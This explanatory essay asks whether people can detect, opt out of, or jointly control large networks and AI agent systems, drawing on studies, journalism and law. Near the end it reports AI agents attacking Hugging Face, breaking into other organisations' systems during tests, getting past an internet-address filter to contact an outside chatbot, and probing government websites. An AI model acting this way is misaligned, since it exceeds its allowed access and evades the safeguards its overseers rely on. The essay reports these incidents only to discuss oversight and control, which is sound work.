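Riedl's agents at least knew that they belonged to a group. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) removed that knowledge too. They gave each of four agents a short arithmetic problem and a place to save notes, described as part of the agent's own workspace. Two of the problems were halves of one calculation. In one run, an agent had to add the digits of 861298 to get 34, and its unseen partner had to add those of 659838 to get 39. Each had to report the product, 1,326, without having the other's number.

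The notes were in fact common to all four agents. With shared notes, both partners gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, compared with none when the notes were private. A second researcher in the same group, working from a written description without the original code, got 47 of 50 and 0 of 50. The effect depended on the model, since some models never saved their working. It also depended on ordinary wording in the instructions. One model used other agents' notes in all 50 runs, but in only one after the team removed a sentence asking agents to check their workspace again before submitting.

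In the run above, an agent working on a separate problem found direct evidence of another agent and misread it. It had saved its answer, 52, and another agent had then saved 77 under the same name. When the first agent looked again, it noted that "the cached 77 is incorrect" and submitted 52. Its instructions gave it no reason to suspect that other agents were present.

People know that other people exist, so their ignorance is different. Someone who rates a restaurant may not know which joint results the rating feeds into. Schneider compares such a person to an ant with no conception of its colony, and describes a *network identification problem* that goes beyond the ant's. Several networks can use the same app, and different organisations may own them, some secretly. Neither users nor specialists could then easily tell where a network begins and ends, and users would not know how many networks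 they belonged to.

### Could outsiders with records do better?

A person trying to detect a network can use data from beyond their own small part of it. Economists are shoppers themselves, but they can study markets by collecting figures from thousands of shops. Schneider grants that groups of people have learned a good deal about markets and ecosystems that no individual fully understands. In the coin example, an observer with both members' notes would find the rule within a few rounds. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) uses Moltbook's archive to measure coordination among agents after it has happened.

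So records can reveal coordination that members miss, but they are hard to analyze for very large groups. Riedl and Rosas say that a full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more parts. Researchers therefore study pairs or small subsets, or use a single number that shows whether synergy or redundancy dominates. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) generated data with complex joint patterns and fitted standard models that allow only for connections between pairs. The models reproduced the averages and pairwise relationships to within about 1%, but consistently underestimated the synergy, and the error grew with the number of variables.

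In the same work, Liardi and colleagues found that synergy dominates almost all large systems chosen at random, which makes it less useful as a sign of anything special. With eight variables of a standard type, they had to generate more than a thousand systems to find one that synergy didn't dominate. Their systems were artificial, and they say that nobody knows whether real ones are similar. If they are, a worldwide network would probably contain a great deal of synergy whether or not it was an agent.

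Members may also show synergy without influencing one another. According to *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026), this can happen when separate things respond to the same environment and its effect on them changes over time. For example, millions of households reacting to the same electricity prices might produce a joint pattern without any contact with one another.

To tell whether a pattern in a group's behaviour comes from an agent, an observer needs to know how the group would behave in other circumstances. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as one agent if treating it as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does, which is close to List's test for group agency. Their example is a learning program made up of an *actor* and a *critic*. The actor chooses actions that the critic will score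 highly, and the critic adjusts its scores to match the real reward. Neither part aims at the reward, but the program as a whole acts as if it did. They also point out that any behaviour fits an agent that is indifferent to every outcome. A useful claim of agency must therefore predict how behaviour changes with the situation.

Records of what happened often can't settle that, so newer methods intervene. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) measures how far an AI agent moves its stated opinion towards a neighbour's, and uses a disturbance to tell whether agents agree because they influence each other or because their models are alike. *Superminds Test* (2026) sends probing agents into a society of agents to test whether the group achieves more than its best member could alone. These methods are practical when researchers control the agents. On a network full of people, they would require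 the platform's permission and, as the Zurich team discovered, the members' consent.

Someone must also look at the right records in time. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* describes an incident in July 2026 in which some 700 of OpenAI's agents acted together in an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI recognised this only afterwards. Regulators may also be looking in the wrong place. Social Europe argues that the European Union's AI Act concentrates on individual models, much as regulators once examined individual banks and overlooked the financial system.

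To detect an agent, an individual therefore mostly has to decide whether to believe people who have the records. Most of us know about inflation or the ozone layer in the same way. This is a reasonable way to learn, and a person without statistical training can still ask whether teams with different data agree and whether they settled on their methods before seeing the results, as Abrahamsson and colleagues did. Individuals can also pool what they see. Two friends can search for the same words and compare their screens, which no lone member could do in the coin example.

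### When the network shapes the evidence

All of this becomes less reliable if the network influences what its members see. Schneider argues that people who get their information through such a system cannot judge its strengths and weaknesses, because they don't know what the system is. The experts they consult may have the same problem.

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) examines a mild version with groups of identical AI agents. An operator can change the group's behaviour by choosing how much its members learn about one another, without changing the agents or their incentives. Across six games, more information generally did no harm, and could help, when the agents' individual behaviour suited the group. It made results worse when agents could free-ride on others' efforts or crowd into the same option, as drivers do when they all hear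 of the same shortcut. An agent that examined itself would find no sign of the steering, because nothing about it had changed.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a manipulative network exists, and looks for credible reports of one. If there is no such network, the chance of finding no reports is 95%. If there is one and it cannot suppress them, the chance is 20%. Finding none should then lower the estimate to

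(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2%.

But if the network can suppress reports so well that the chance of finding none is again 95%, the estimate stays at 10%. The search gives this person no reason to be less or more suspicious, although people who believe in a hidden power often treat the lack of evidence as a sign of how well it hides.

In *The Singularity of the Human Hive Mind*, Sirois wonders whether we could ever detect a self-aware internet, and suspects that if rebellion against a hive mind were possible, "we probably would not even know it". That may be true of a network that completely controls its members' evidence, but we couldn't disprove that such a network exists, and that is a poor reason to believe in it. Complete control would also be very hard to achieve. By Ashby's law, a censor would have to counter every way people might find something out, including old books,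 unconnected instruments and conversations on a walk.

Partial control is more plausible, and some tests still work under it. The app cannot influence the coin that the woman uses to decide whether to open it. A network could hide its day-to-day effect on her spending only by doing less to change it, or by altering her notes, which is difficult if she keeps them in pencil.

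## Could one person opt out?

The woman with the coin could also delete her news app for good. Whether that counts as leaving depends on what she wants to get away from. One person can often stop using a network if she accepts the inconvenience. Whether its owner can still record her, or work out what she is like, depends partly on her friends, and hardly anyone can escape the network's effects.

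### Not using it

In *Life Without the Tech Giants* (Gizmodo, 2019), the American journalist Kashmir Hill describes her attempt to live without Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Apple. She gave up each company for a week and then all five at once. To enforce this, the technologist Dhruv Mehrotra sent her internet traffic through a private network that blocked the companies' addresses, including more than 23 million owned by Amazon. On a normal day her devices sent about two million packets of data, 60% of them to the five companies.

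The block was much stricter than a boycott, because many other businesses rent computers from Amazon and Google. In the final week, according to Hill's account in Gizmodo (2019), Netflix and Spotify stopped working, and so did every obvious way of sending a large audio file to a podcast host in New York. Mozilla's file-sharing service ran on Google's computers. The website of Onionshare, a tool for sending files privately, ran on Amazon's, and GitHub, the other place to get it, belonged to Microsoft. Hill eventually downloaded Onionshare from its author's own server, with an expert telling her which commands to type.

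The experiment also inconvenienced other people. A friend visiting from New York sent Hill messages for days on Signal, which Amazon hosted, and got no reply. Hill's husband, who had declined to join the experiment, saying he had "a real job", did the same because he forgot she had stopped using Signal.

Hill concluded that she could avoid Apple but not the other four. She warned that her needs, as a journalist with a small child, might differ from other people's. Suddenly giving up a service for a week is also probably harder than living in a way that doesn't depend on it. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, lived that way. He ran his own email, had no mobile phone and preferred to pay in cash. But he told Hill that many people could not do the same, such as employees who must record their hours in an app that runs only on iPhone or Android.

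More recently, in October 2025, the writer A. J. Jacobs tried to avoid AI for 48 hours in New York, which he described in a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald. He ruled out machine learning (programs that adjust their predictions as new data arrive) as well as chatbots and image generators. He unlocked his phone with a passcode because face recognition uses AI. Paying for lunch was harder because card companies and cash machines use AI to detect fraud. The restaurant manager refused to barter, so he paid with $20 bills. He never reached a person on eBay's telephone line.

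Jacobs played much of this for laughs, and he defined AI so broadly that he could hardly have succeeded. He also admitted that some of his research came from ChatGPT. Still, his two days show that people can decline AI offered to them as a product, such as a chatbot or a photo filter, but usually can't decline AI that an institution uses internally. A bank customer can't get an account without fraud detection, and other customers would have reason to object if the bank offered one. An employee whose firm uses software to assign shifts can normally avoid it only by changing jobs.

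Public services make opting out harder in one respect, because people can't switch to another tax agency. Hill met a professor who regularly blocked Google on his computer but had to turn the blocker off to pay his taxes, because the American tax agency's website used Google's software to measure its traffic.

### Not being recorded or modelled

When someone closes an account, their friends keep posting. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell estimated how much a company could still learn about that person from the friends' posts in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017). They collected about 31 million public posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each mentioned most often, and measured how predictable each user's next word was.

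Their method relies on repetition. At each word, they looked for the shortest phrase beginning there that the user had not written before. People who repeat themselves have to go on for longer before they write something new, so a long average means low uncertainty:

uncertainty in bits per word = log₂(number of words) ÷ average length of the shortest new phrase.

For a user who has written 10,000 words and whose shortest new phrases average two words, this is 13.3 ÷ 2 ≈ 6.6 bits, a typical value for people in the study. Guessing that user's next word is about as hard as guessing one of 2^6.6 ≈ 97 equally likely words, although the average user had a vocabulary of about 5,000. To find out what friends contribute, the researchers searched the friends' earlier posts for the same phrases.

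They used the uncertainty to calculate a ceiling, the share of next words that a perfect program could get right. All the figures except the one for the user's own posts are estimates for an unlimited number of accounts.

| Posts available to the program | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 53% |
| Strangers' | 51.2% |
| Friends' | 60.8% |
| Friends' and the user's own | 64.0% |

Eight or nine friends were enough to match the user's own posts. Bagrow and colleagues conclude that a platform could keep about 95% of its potential accuracy after a user left (60.8 ÷ 64.0). That figure is correct but gives friends credit for a lot of ordinary English, since strangers' posts alone reach 51.2%. If we count only the improvement over strangers, friends supply

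(60.8 − 51.2) ÷ (64.0 − 51.2) = 9.6 ÷ 12.8 = 75%.

Three-quarters is still a large share for someone who has deleted everything. But the study set an upper limit on prediction without making any predictions, and predicting the next word in a post is very different from predicting a person's politics or health. The friends were also writing while the user was still on Twitter, and some of their posts were presumably replies to the user. As Bagrow and colleagues acknowledge, friends may behave differently once someone has left, and old information goes out of date.

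A company may also learn about people who never joined, usually from its members' address books. If two members upload their contacts and both lists include the same dentist, who isn't a member, the company knows her number and two of her acquaintances. Such a file on a non-member is called a *shadow profile*. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) found that members' contact lists were enough to deduce a substantial proportion of the relationships between non-members.

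Researchers can't easily test guesses about people who aren't in their data, so *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) began with members who withhold some information. It used 3.4 million public profiles from Friendster, an early social network, and hid some members' sexual orientation from a program that still had data on their friends. Up to 60% of the women the program identified as gay had described themselves that way, compared with about 2% of all the members tested. But it identified only 2% to 4% of the gay women. Such a program would be nearly useless for a census but still dangerous to the women it identified, rightly or wrongly.

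David Garcia, one of the three, then used the order in which people had joined Friendster. Someone who signed up in 2005, for example, was not yet a member in 2004, so a researcher can guess something about them from the 2004 data and check it against their later profile. In Garcia (2017), *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, predictions about future members improved as the network grew and as more of its members shared their contact lists, and each effect strengthened the other.

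Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, repeated the exercise on a network that was still running. They took about 1,000 Twitter users and looked only at contacts who had joined earlier and had used Twitter's phone app, which they treated as a sign that those contacts had shared their address books. They guessed that each user lived in the city where most of these contacts lived. They got the city right 32% of the time, and half the guesses were within 68.7 km. Guesses based on randomly chosen users had a median error of 6,309 km, but those users came from all over the world, so knowing a person's country would already remove much of that error. Still, other researchers who had full information about users typically achieved errors of 28 to 57 km, so a crude guess about someone who had not yet joined was fairly close to that accuracy.

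Over the whole group, the same method did no better than chance at predicting what people wrote about themselves in their profiles, though it did better for people with an above-average number of contacts. All these "non-members" also joined in the end, and people who never join may have different friends. A friend's membership makes some facts about a person easier to guess, especially if many other friends are members too. The line "If your friend is on a social platform, so are you", in Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, overstates this.

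None of this research established that companies build shadow profiles; Garcia and colleagues showed only that they could. There is better evidence that companies collect data on non-members. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Congress in 2018 that Facebook did this, for what he described as security purposes. A company can delete the data it has collected about someone who asks to leave, but deleting a guess about them achieves little if the company can make it again from other people's data.

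### Not being affected

On the first morning of his experiment in avoiding AI, Jacobs switched off the kitchen light his wife had just turned on, because the city's electricity company uses AI to monitor voltage and prevent breakdowns. The water system uses machine learning to anticipate demand, so he had collected rainwater in a bowl. He had also bought a solar generator, but by the end of the second day it had run out and he was writing by candlelight. He could not have kept a family in a flat that way for a year.

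He scored everything from 1 to 10 by how much it involved AI. Spam email got 10, and the maple outside his window got 1 because the parks department uses AI to count the city's trees. A scale suits this kind of opting out better than a yes or no, because sitting under a tree that AI has counted harms nobody, and a person who objects to AI in general may reasonably care only about things with high scores.

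Many effects also come from other people's choices. If a town's bookshop closes because most customers start buying their books online, a customer who never shopped online loses the shop too. Leaving can even make a network's effects worse. Gillmor gave the example of a person who isn't invited to a party because the invitations went out on Facebook. Hill had to book a trip to South Africa through a travel agent, which cost more, and she paid 48 euros for a year of email from a company that did not scan her messages.

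The Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Bay of Bengal and drive visitors away, may come closest to full independence. But the Indian government forbids outsiders to approach the island, so the islanders' isolation depends partly on the restraint of a state they have no dealings with.

### What the law gives one person

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protects people who never joined a service as well as its users. Anyone can ask a company what data it holds on them and, with exceptions, have it erased. They can also forbid the company to use the data for direct marketing. But someone who never joined has to guess which companies to ask.

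Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A bank's automatic refusal of an online loan application is the standard example. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human review and contest the decision.

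The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes a great deal. For years the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare-benefit claims its officials should check. Such an authority can argue that a human made every decision, even though the model determined whom the officials investigated. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. Article 22 can therefore still apply when a bank clerk approves whatever the score suggests.

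The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword the article so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The EU's directive on platform work, which covers couriers and drivers who get their jobs through an app, is stricter. It allows only a human to suspend or dismiss such a worker, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

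Article 22 gives a loan applicant a second opinion at most, and the applicant still needs the loan. The reviewer may also have seen the score first and be reluctant to overrule it. Most of a large network's effects on people fall outside the article, because a recommended video or a slightly higher price rarely counts as a significant decision about one person.

### The price of leaving alone

Suppose each member of a messaging network gets a benefit of 5 if everyone stays. If everyone left, they would meet more often and each would get 8. But a member who leaves alone loses touch with the others and gets −20. Assume a member who stays after everyone else has left gets 0.

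| | Everyone else stays | Everyone else leaves |
|---|---|---|
| You stay | 5 | 0 |
| You leave | −20 | 8 |

Each member would gain 3 if everyone left together but lose 25 by leaving alone, so everyone stays. This collective trap differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by breaking an agreement whatever the others do. Here, an agreement to leave would hold once everyone had left, because anyone who went back alone would drop from 8 to 0.

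The difficulty is getting there. If *p* is the chance that everyone else will leave, leaving is the better choice when

8*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > 5(1 − *p*), so *p* > 25/33 ≈ 76%.

A member who thinks there is a 70% chance that the others will leave should still stay, and a few announcements from enthusiasts will not be enough to change that.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for such a trap among college students, using TikTok and Instagram. Real money depended on the students' answers, so they had a reason to answer honestly. In a 2023 draft, Bursztyn and colleagues reported that users asked for an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept it, and $47 to give up Instagram. But users were willing to pay an average of $28 to have TikTok deactivated for both themselves and the other students, and $10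 for Instagram.

These answers have the same form as the example. If we set the value of everyone leaving TikTok at $0, everyone staying is worth −$28 to the average user, and being the only one to leave is worth −28 − 59 = −$87. An economist using the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, would see only the $59 and conclude that TikTok made its users better off. Both platforms had positive value by that measure, but negative value once the researchers counted the harm to people who are left out.

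The experiment covered a break of only four weeks, and its subjects were students, who may care more than most people about what their peers are watching. The averages also obscure the users who like the app. People may be wrong about how they would feel, and how leaving actually affects their happiness is a separate question. Still, the result weakens the case for treating a network's popularity as proof that its members are glad it exists.

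Heylighen comes close to doing that. In his FAQ for Principia Cybernetica Web, he compares future outsiders to the rare people who refuse to use a car, a telephone or a television. He expects few people to stay outside the global brain because its benefits will be so hard to resist. He is probably right that few will, but elsewhere in the FAQ he expects people to join for a different reason, to avoid being left behind. Someone who joins for the benefits is better off because the network exists, while someone who joins to avoid being left behind may be worse off than before it existed. The payments that the students asked for and offered can distinguish these reasons, which a count of members can't do. For many of the students, the fear of being left out seems to have mattered more.

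### Leaving as a group

The 76% in the example may apply only to the people a member deals with, not to the whole network. If her benefits come from 20 regular contacts and fall in proportion to how many of them leave, she does better by leaving once 16 have gone, whatever the rest of the network does. People who deal mostly with one another can therefore leave together even when each would lose too much by leaving alone.

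The best-known example is the Amish, a Christian community of about 400,000 people, mostly in the United States, who live in small church districts. Each district decides which technologies its members may use. Many districts forbid members to own a car but let them ride in someone else's, or allow a telephone in a shed at the end of the lane but not in the house. A farmer without a car is not isolated if his neighbours, customers and church are all a buggy ride away.

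The Amish have mostly limited what they use, without leaving the economy. They sell furniture and milk at market prices, pay taxes and go to hospital. Government offices and banks have records on them, and a drought or a recession affects them as it does other farmers. Still, they chose which connections to keep, which is more than most people manage.

Amish history only partly supports Heylighen's prediction of tolerance. American states fined and jailed Amish fathers in the mid-twentieth century for keeping teenagers out of high school. Congress exempted self-employed Amish from social security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not make Amish children attend school beyond the eighth grade. The Amish gained this tolerance after decades of conflict, and they were an organised religious community with sympathetic lawyers. A lone parent with the same objections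 would have had a much weaker case.

Heylighen also considered whether whole countries might leave and form a rival global brain. He thought this very unlikely, because technological progress accelerates and a small difference in speed would grow until the slower bloc had to open up, as he believed the Cold War had shown. China complicates this argument. It has blocked Facebook and Google for more than a decade, and its own companies have built services and AI systems that compete with American ones. But China kept trading with everyone else, and its citizens exchanged one set of large networks for another, so a country's exit doesn't let its citizens opt out.

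The Amish have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Young people choose whether to be baptised, usually around the age of 20, and most of them stay. A baptised member who later wants a car and a smartphone has to leave on their own, and in many districts their family will no longer eat at the same table as them.

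## Could people control or stop it together?

An Amish district can limit cars and telephones for all its members, which few of them could manage alone. Heylighen claims that the global brain would cease to exist if people stopped using it, but that would take the same kind of joint action on a far larger scale. His claim is nearly true by definition for a network made up of people editing, searching and replying, but less obviously true for AI agents, which can keep trading with one another after their customers have lost interest, as long as somebody pays for the computers.

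### What stopping would take

Even if a network depends entirely on its users, they can stop it only if they know there is something to stop, agree to stop it, act at about the same time, and can live without what it supplies.

Knowledge may be the easiest of these. Most members would have to rely on specialists who have records to tell them that the network was acting as one agent, but they don't need to believe that to want it gone. Anger about prices or about what an app does to children would be enough.

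Agreement is harder because any large network suits some of its members very well. If 95% of three billion users left, the remaining 150 million would still form a network slightly larger than Russia's population.

Timing matters because of the collective trap, in which whoever leaves first loses the most. A conditional pledge can help. Members promise to leave on a fixed date if, say, 80% of their contacts have signed by then. Someone who would never leave first can safely sign, provided the others keep their word. This could work for the parents of one school class. With billions of people, somebody would have to count the signatures, and the organizers would probably have to run the campaign on the network they were trying to end.

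The last condition gets harder to meet the longer a network lasts. A town that has relied on online shopping for a year still has empty shops and people who know how to run them, but after 20 years it may have neither.

### What it means to be in control

People might prefer to keep the network and change what it does. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Getting an outcome doesn't count as control if it would have happened anyway, like the sunrise, or if it came about by luck, like a lottery win.

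Chin and colleagues define control as people's ability to get what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, whereas most writing on the subject is about whether people can restrain AI systems. By their definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, for example if fake evidence written by AI overwhelms the courts. Stopping a system is also not the same as having control. A country that switched off its payment system and then couldn't buy wheat would have stopped the system at the expense of something more important, its food supply.

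They give four requirements for control. The controller must be able to choose and change their goals. They must have a working *control loop*, in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. The controller must also have the requisite variety described by Ashby's law. Finally, the parts of whatever the controller uses to reach their goals must have compatible enough aims.

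These requirements apply differently to a person, an organisation and humanity. A person runs the whole loop, so no subordinates can work against them, but they can notice and do very little. An organisation can do much more, but its loop depends on many people. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had allegedly produced. According to reports that Chin and colleagues cite, seven people took part in the four-stage approval, and some of them signed without opening the attachments.

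Humanity has no central authority, no explicit goals and no control loop that anyone designed, but Chin and colleagues find that it managed something similar when it banned CFCs. People detected the damage to the ozone layer, decided together and intervened, and the layer is gradually recovering. The process was slow, with 13 years between the first scientific warning in 1974 and the treaty in 1987.

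### A payment system run by agents

Imagine that a country's banks let AI agents handle their payments. The agents decide which payments look fraudulent, route the rest, and lend one another money for a few hours when an account runs short. No human approves individual payments.

A tenant who wants to pay her rent on Friday can set that goal and check whether the money arrived. If the agents reject the payment, she can call her bank or try another card. She usually has control over whether her rent gets paid, but not over the system.

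A bank can adjust its own agents or switch them off, but trouble may start between banks, where none of them can see all of it. Suppose that agents treat a refusal by another bank as a sign of fraud, so one mistaken refusal leads to more. The number of mistakes starts at 10 and doubles every five minutes (the figures are invented):

- after 15 minutes: 10 × 2³ = 80 mistaken refusals
- after 90 minutes: 10 × 2¹⁸ ≈ 2.6 million.

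If a central bank watches the figures as they come in and can suspend the warnings between banks within 15 minutes, it will have 80 angry customers. If it gets a report once an hour and needs another half an hour to reach the right people, it may have 2.6 million. The bank has the same legal powers and off switch in both cases, and the only difference is how quickly it detects the problem and responds. If the agents also work across borders, no central bank has authority over all of them. Governments would have to negotiate, possibly with conflicting aims, while the refusals kept doubling.

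The central bank could also order every agent shut off and have clerks and cash handle payments instead. Suppose they can handle 20% of normal payments, but food, medicine, fuel and wages account for 35%. The order would be lawful and technically simple, but no sensible governor would give it because essential payments would fail. If the country had kept enough clerks and cash to handle 40%, the governor could give the order in an emergency. Control therefore depends partly on paying for spare capacity that seems wasteful in normal times.

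Spare capacity also includes people who still know how to do the work. Chin and colleagues cite trials in which people solved problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. On fractions, they then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. Part of the gap may come from the sudden withdrawal, and a short fractions test is very different from running a bank. But bank staff who had not processed a payment by hand for ten years would probably be no better prepared.

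The payments company Klarna changed course. It reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, and it greatly slowed its hiring. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company committed to rehiring people. It could do so because people still knew the job. Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI systems responsibility in small, reversible steps, and going back a step when a system does worse than what it replaced.

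### Governments that switch it off

Governments already disconnect people from the internet, the largest network there is. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 shutdowns the year before. They wrote the report for the digital-rights organisation Access Now and a coalition that campaigns against shutdowns. Myanmar had 95 shutdowns, India 65, Pakistan 20 and Russia 19. According to The Wire, 195 of the total occurred in 11 Asia-Pacific countries, and only 28 countries had a shutdown in 2016.

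Some shutdowns block one platform, such as WhatsApp, while others cut off a district or nearly a whole country, as Iran's government did during mass protests at the start of 2026. Each counts as one shutdown, so the rise from 304 to 313 doesn't show that more people were offline. The true number may be higher, because Rosson and Anthonio rely on technical measurements, news reports and personal accounts. At least 75 of the shutdowns continued into 2026.

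Their report describes the deaths and danger that come with internet shutdowns. In January 2025 Myanmar's army cut the internet and phone lines in Tamu township while it was bombing nearby towns. An aid worker said people ran for shelter the moment their phones lost signal, because they had learned that an air strike usually followed. In Iran, rights monitors had confirmed 7,002 killings by 12 February 2026. The Internet Society (2026) also warns that shutdowns can endanger people's health, and notes that the UN Human Rights Council condemned such deliberate disruption in 2016.

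These cases show that a state can stop its part of the network, sometimes for months, but not that anyone could stop the whole network, since the internet kept running everywhere else. Even a local shutdown takes constant effort, because people turn to satellite connections. Those enforcing the shutdowns cut these connections 14 times in 2025, up from four in 2024. Outsiders, rather than the country's own government, imposed 18 of the shutdowns.

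Shutdowns are also poor examples of joint control, because the people who lost their connection had not agreed to it. Armed conflict triggered 125 of them and protests triggered 64, so they mostly show states controlling people. Campaigners have good reason to want to end states' power to impose them. A West African regional court has ruled a shutdown in Senegal unlawful, and lawmakers in Bangladesh have proposed a ban. A country with such limits could still respond to dangerous AI agents, because an emergency order could disconnect particular data centres and leave everyone's phones working.

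### Companies that pause

AI companies can stop their own systems without disconnecting the public. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. Axios reported in August that this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's agents had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

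OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got past a filter on internet addresses and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

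A company can meet the conditions for stopping far more easily than the public can. It owns the records, its managers can decide in a day, and it loses mostly time and future income. But each of the two companies stopped only its own work. A company that pauses alone also gives its rivals time to catch up.

Industry leaders have since called for the whole field to "pace the frontier". War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* warns that this could become "performative restraint", because the companies still have considerable power to define the risks and set the terms on which others examine them. The pauses were real and required sacrifices, but the public mostly relies on the companies' accounts of what they stopped and why they restarted.

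A joint pause might need few participants. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses connected to their own software in 2025. If the three agreed, they could halt a large share of the world's business agents in an afternoon. Reaching agreement would be relatively easy, but customers might be unable to cope without the agents. Because so few companies supply these services, a fault at one could also stop many businesses.

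Some agents would also be beyond the three companies' control. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, the AI researcher Joshua Joseph explains that to shut off an agent nobody controls, someone has to trace the harmful act to the agent, find the hardware it is running on and whoever is responsible for it, and be able to force that hardware to stop. Each step can fail. The hardware may be in a country that ignores the request, or the agent may not run in a single place.

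### When no single actor did it

If the payment agents wrongly refuse the tenant's rent and she is evicted, she may want to sue. Courts are good at following a chain from an actor to an action to a harm. Social Europe argues that agents can break this chain, because thousands of interactions may contribute to the harm. The tenant's bank reacted to a warning from another bank, which had reacted to a third. The banks could blame the company that built the model, and that company could blame the way the banks had connected it.

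*How to Count AIs*, a law article, adds that a court must first establish which AI committed the act. That is difficult because agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, split and merge. A "single" agent may already consist of several running copies of different models. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes one agent dividing a task among thousands of others, after which no human can easily reconstruct who decided what.

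Weinstock, Joseph and the law professor Jonathan Zittrain propose borrowing from medieval English animal law to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is responsible for them. A city's advice chatbot is a Pomeranian, whose owner pays for its mistakes, and an AI system that drives a car is a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. Low-risk systems without an owner are foxes, which people mostly tolerate, and dangerous ones are wolves. The scheme makes it clear when an owner must pay, but it classifies systems one at a time. Joseph expects some harm to come from swarms of low-risk agents that are harmful only in aggregate, and the scheme would still classify each of those agents as low-risk.

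Tests of individual models can miss such harm too. In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), the network scientist Andrea Baronchelli describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues had AI agents play a game that rewarded each agent for choosing the same name as its partner. The agents settled on common names, and a group could develop a strong preference for one name even though none of its members showed that preference alone. A preference for a name is harmless, but a group of agents that screened job applicants might come to prefer one kind of applicant in the same way, and testing each agent separately would not reveal the problem.

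The law has some ways to deal with harm that has many causes. Governments limit the total catch of a fishery even though no single boat depletes it, and a court can sometimes make several companies pay for damage they caused together. These methods work best when someone can measure the total and identify the participants. *Governing AI Agents* argues that the usual ways of controlling an agent, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

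### Rules for the places where agents meet

Ben Bariach and Harry Law think governments and companies should work on the surroundings of AI agents as seriously as they work on the agents themselves. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Noema, 2026), they imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten come home with a full catch. Because the boats that ignored the warning did better, fewer may turn back next time. Training more agents to be like the ninety won't solve this if the remaining ten keep profiting from ignoring warnings.

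A fine could change the result. If ignoring the warning earns a boat an extra 1,000, it is worth turning back only when

chance of being caught × fine > 1,000.

The fine has to be more than 5,000 if the chance of being caught is 20%, but only more than 1,250 if the chance is 80%. A rule for agents works the same way, provided someone can identify the offender and make its owner pay.

Someone has to set and enforce the shared rules, however, and a company that runs a marketplace for agents could write rules that favour its own agents. Baronchelli thinks the most likely outcome is a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. A state could enforce the rules instead, but it might treat its critics as offenders. The rules are therefore trustworthy only to the extent that people can challenge whoever enforces them.

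Identification makes such rules enforceable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents, because even a well-trained agent can't assure a stranger that a human will be held responsible for what it does. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* lists three functions for these systems: linking actions to particular agents, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and responding to harmful actions, sometimes by reversing them. In the payment example, a record of which warning led to which refusal would let the central bank find the first mistake and undo the ones that followed.

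The same record would show what everybody bought. A state could use it to track its opponents, and a company could use it to set prices. Giving each agent a number would reduce this danger if a separate body kept the owners' names and released them only by court order. This would do little to protect people where courts are not independent. Registration could also favour large firms, since small developers may find the paperwork harder to afford.

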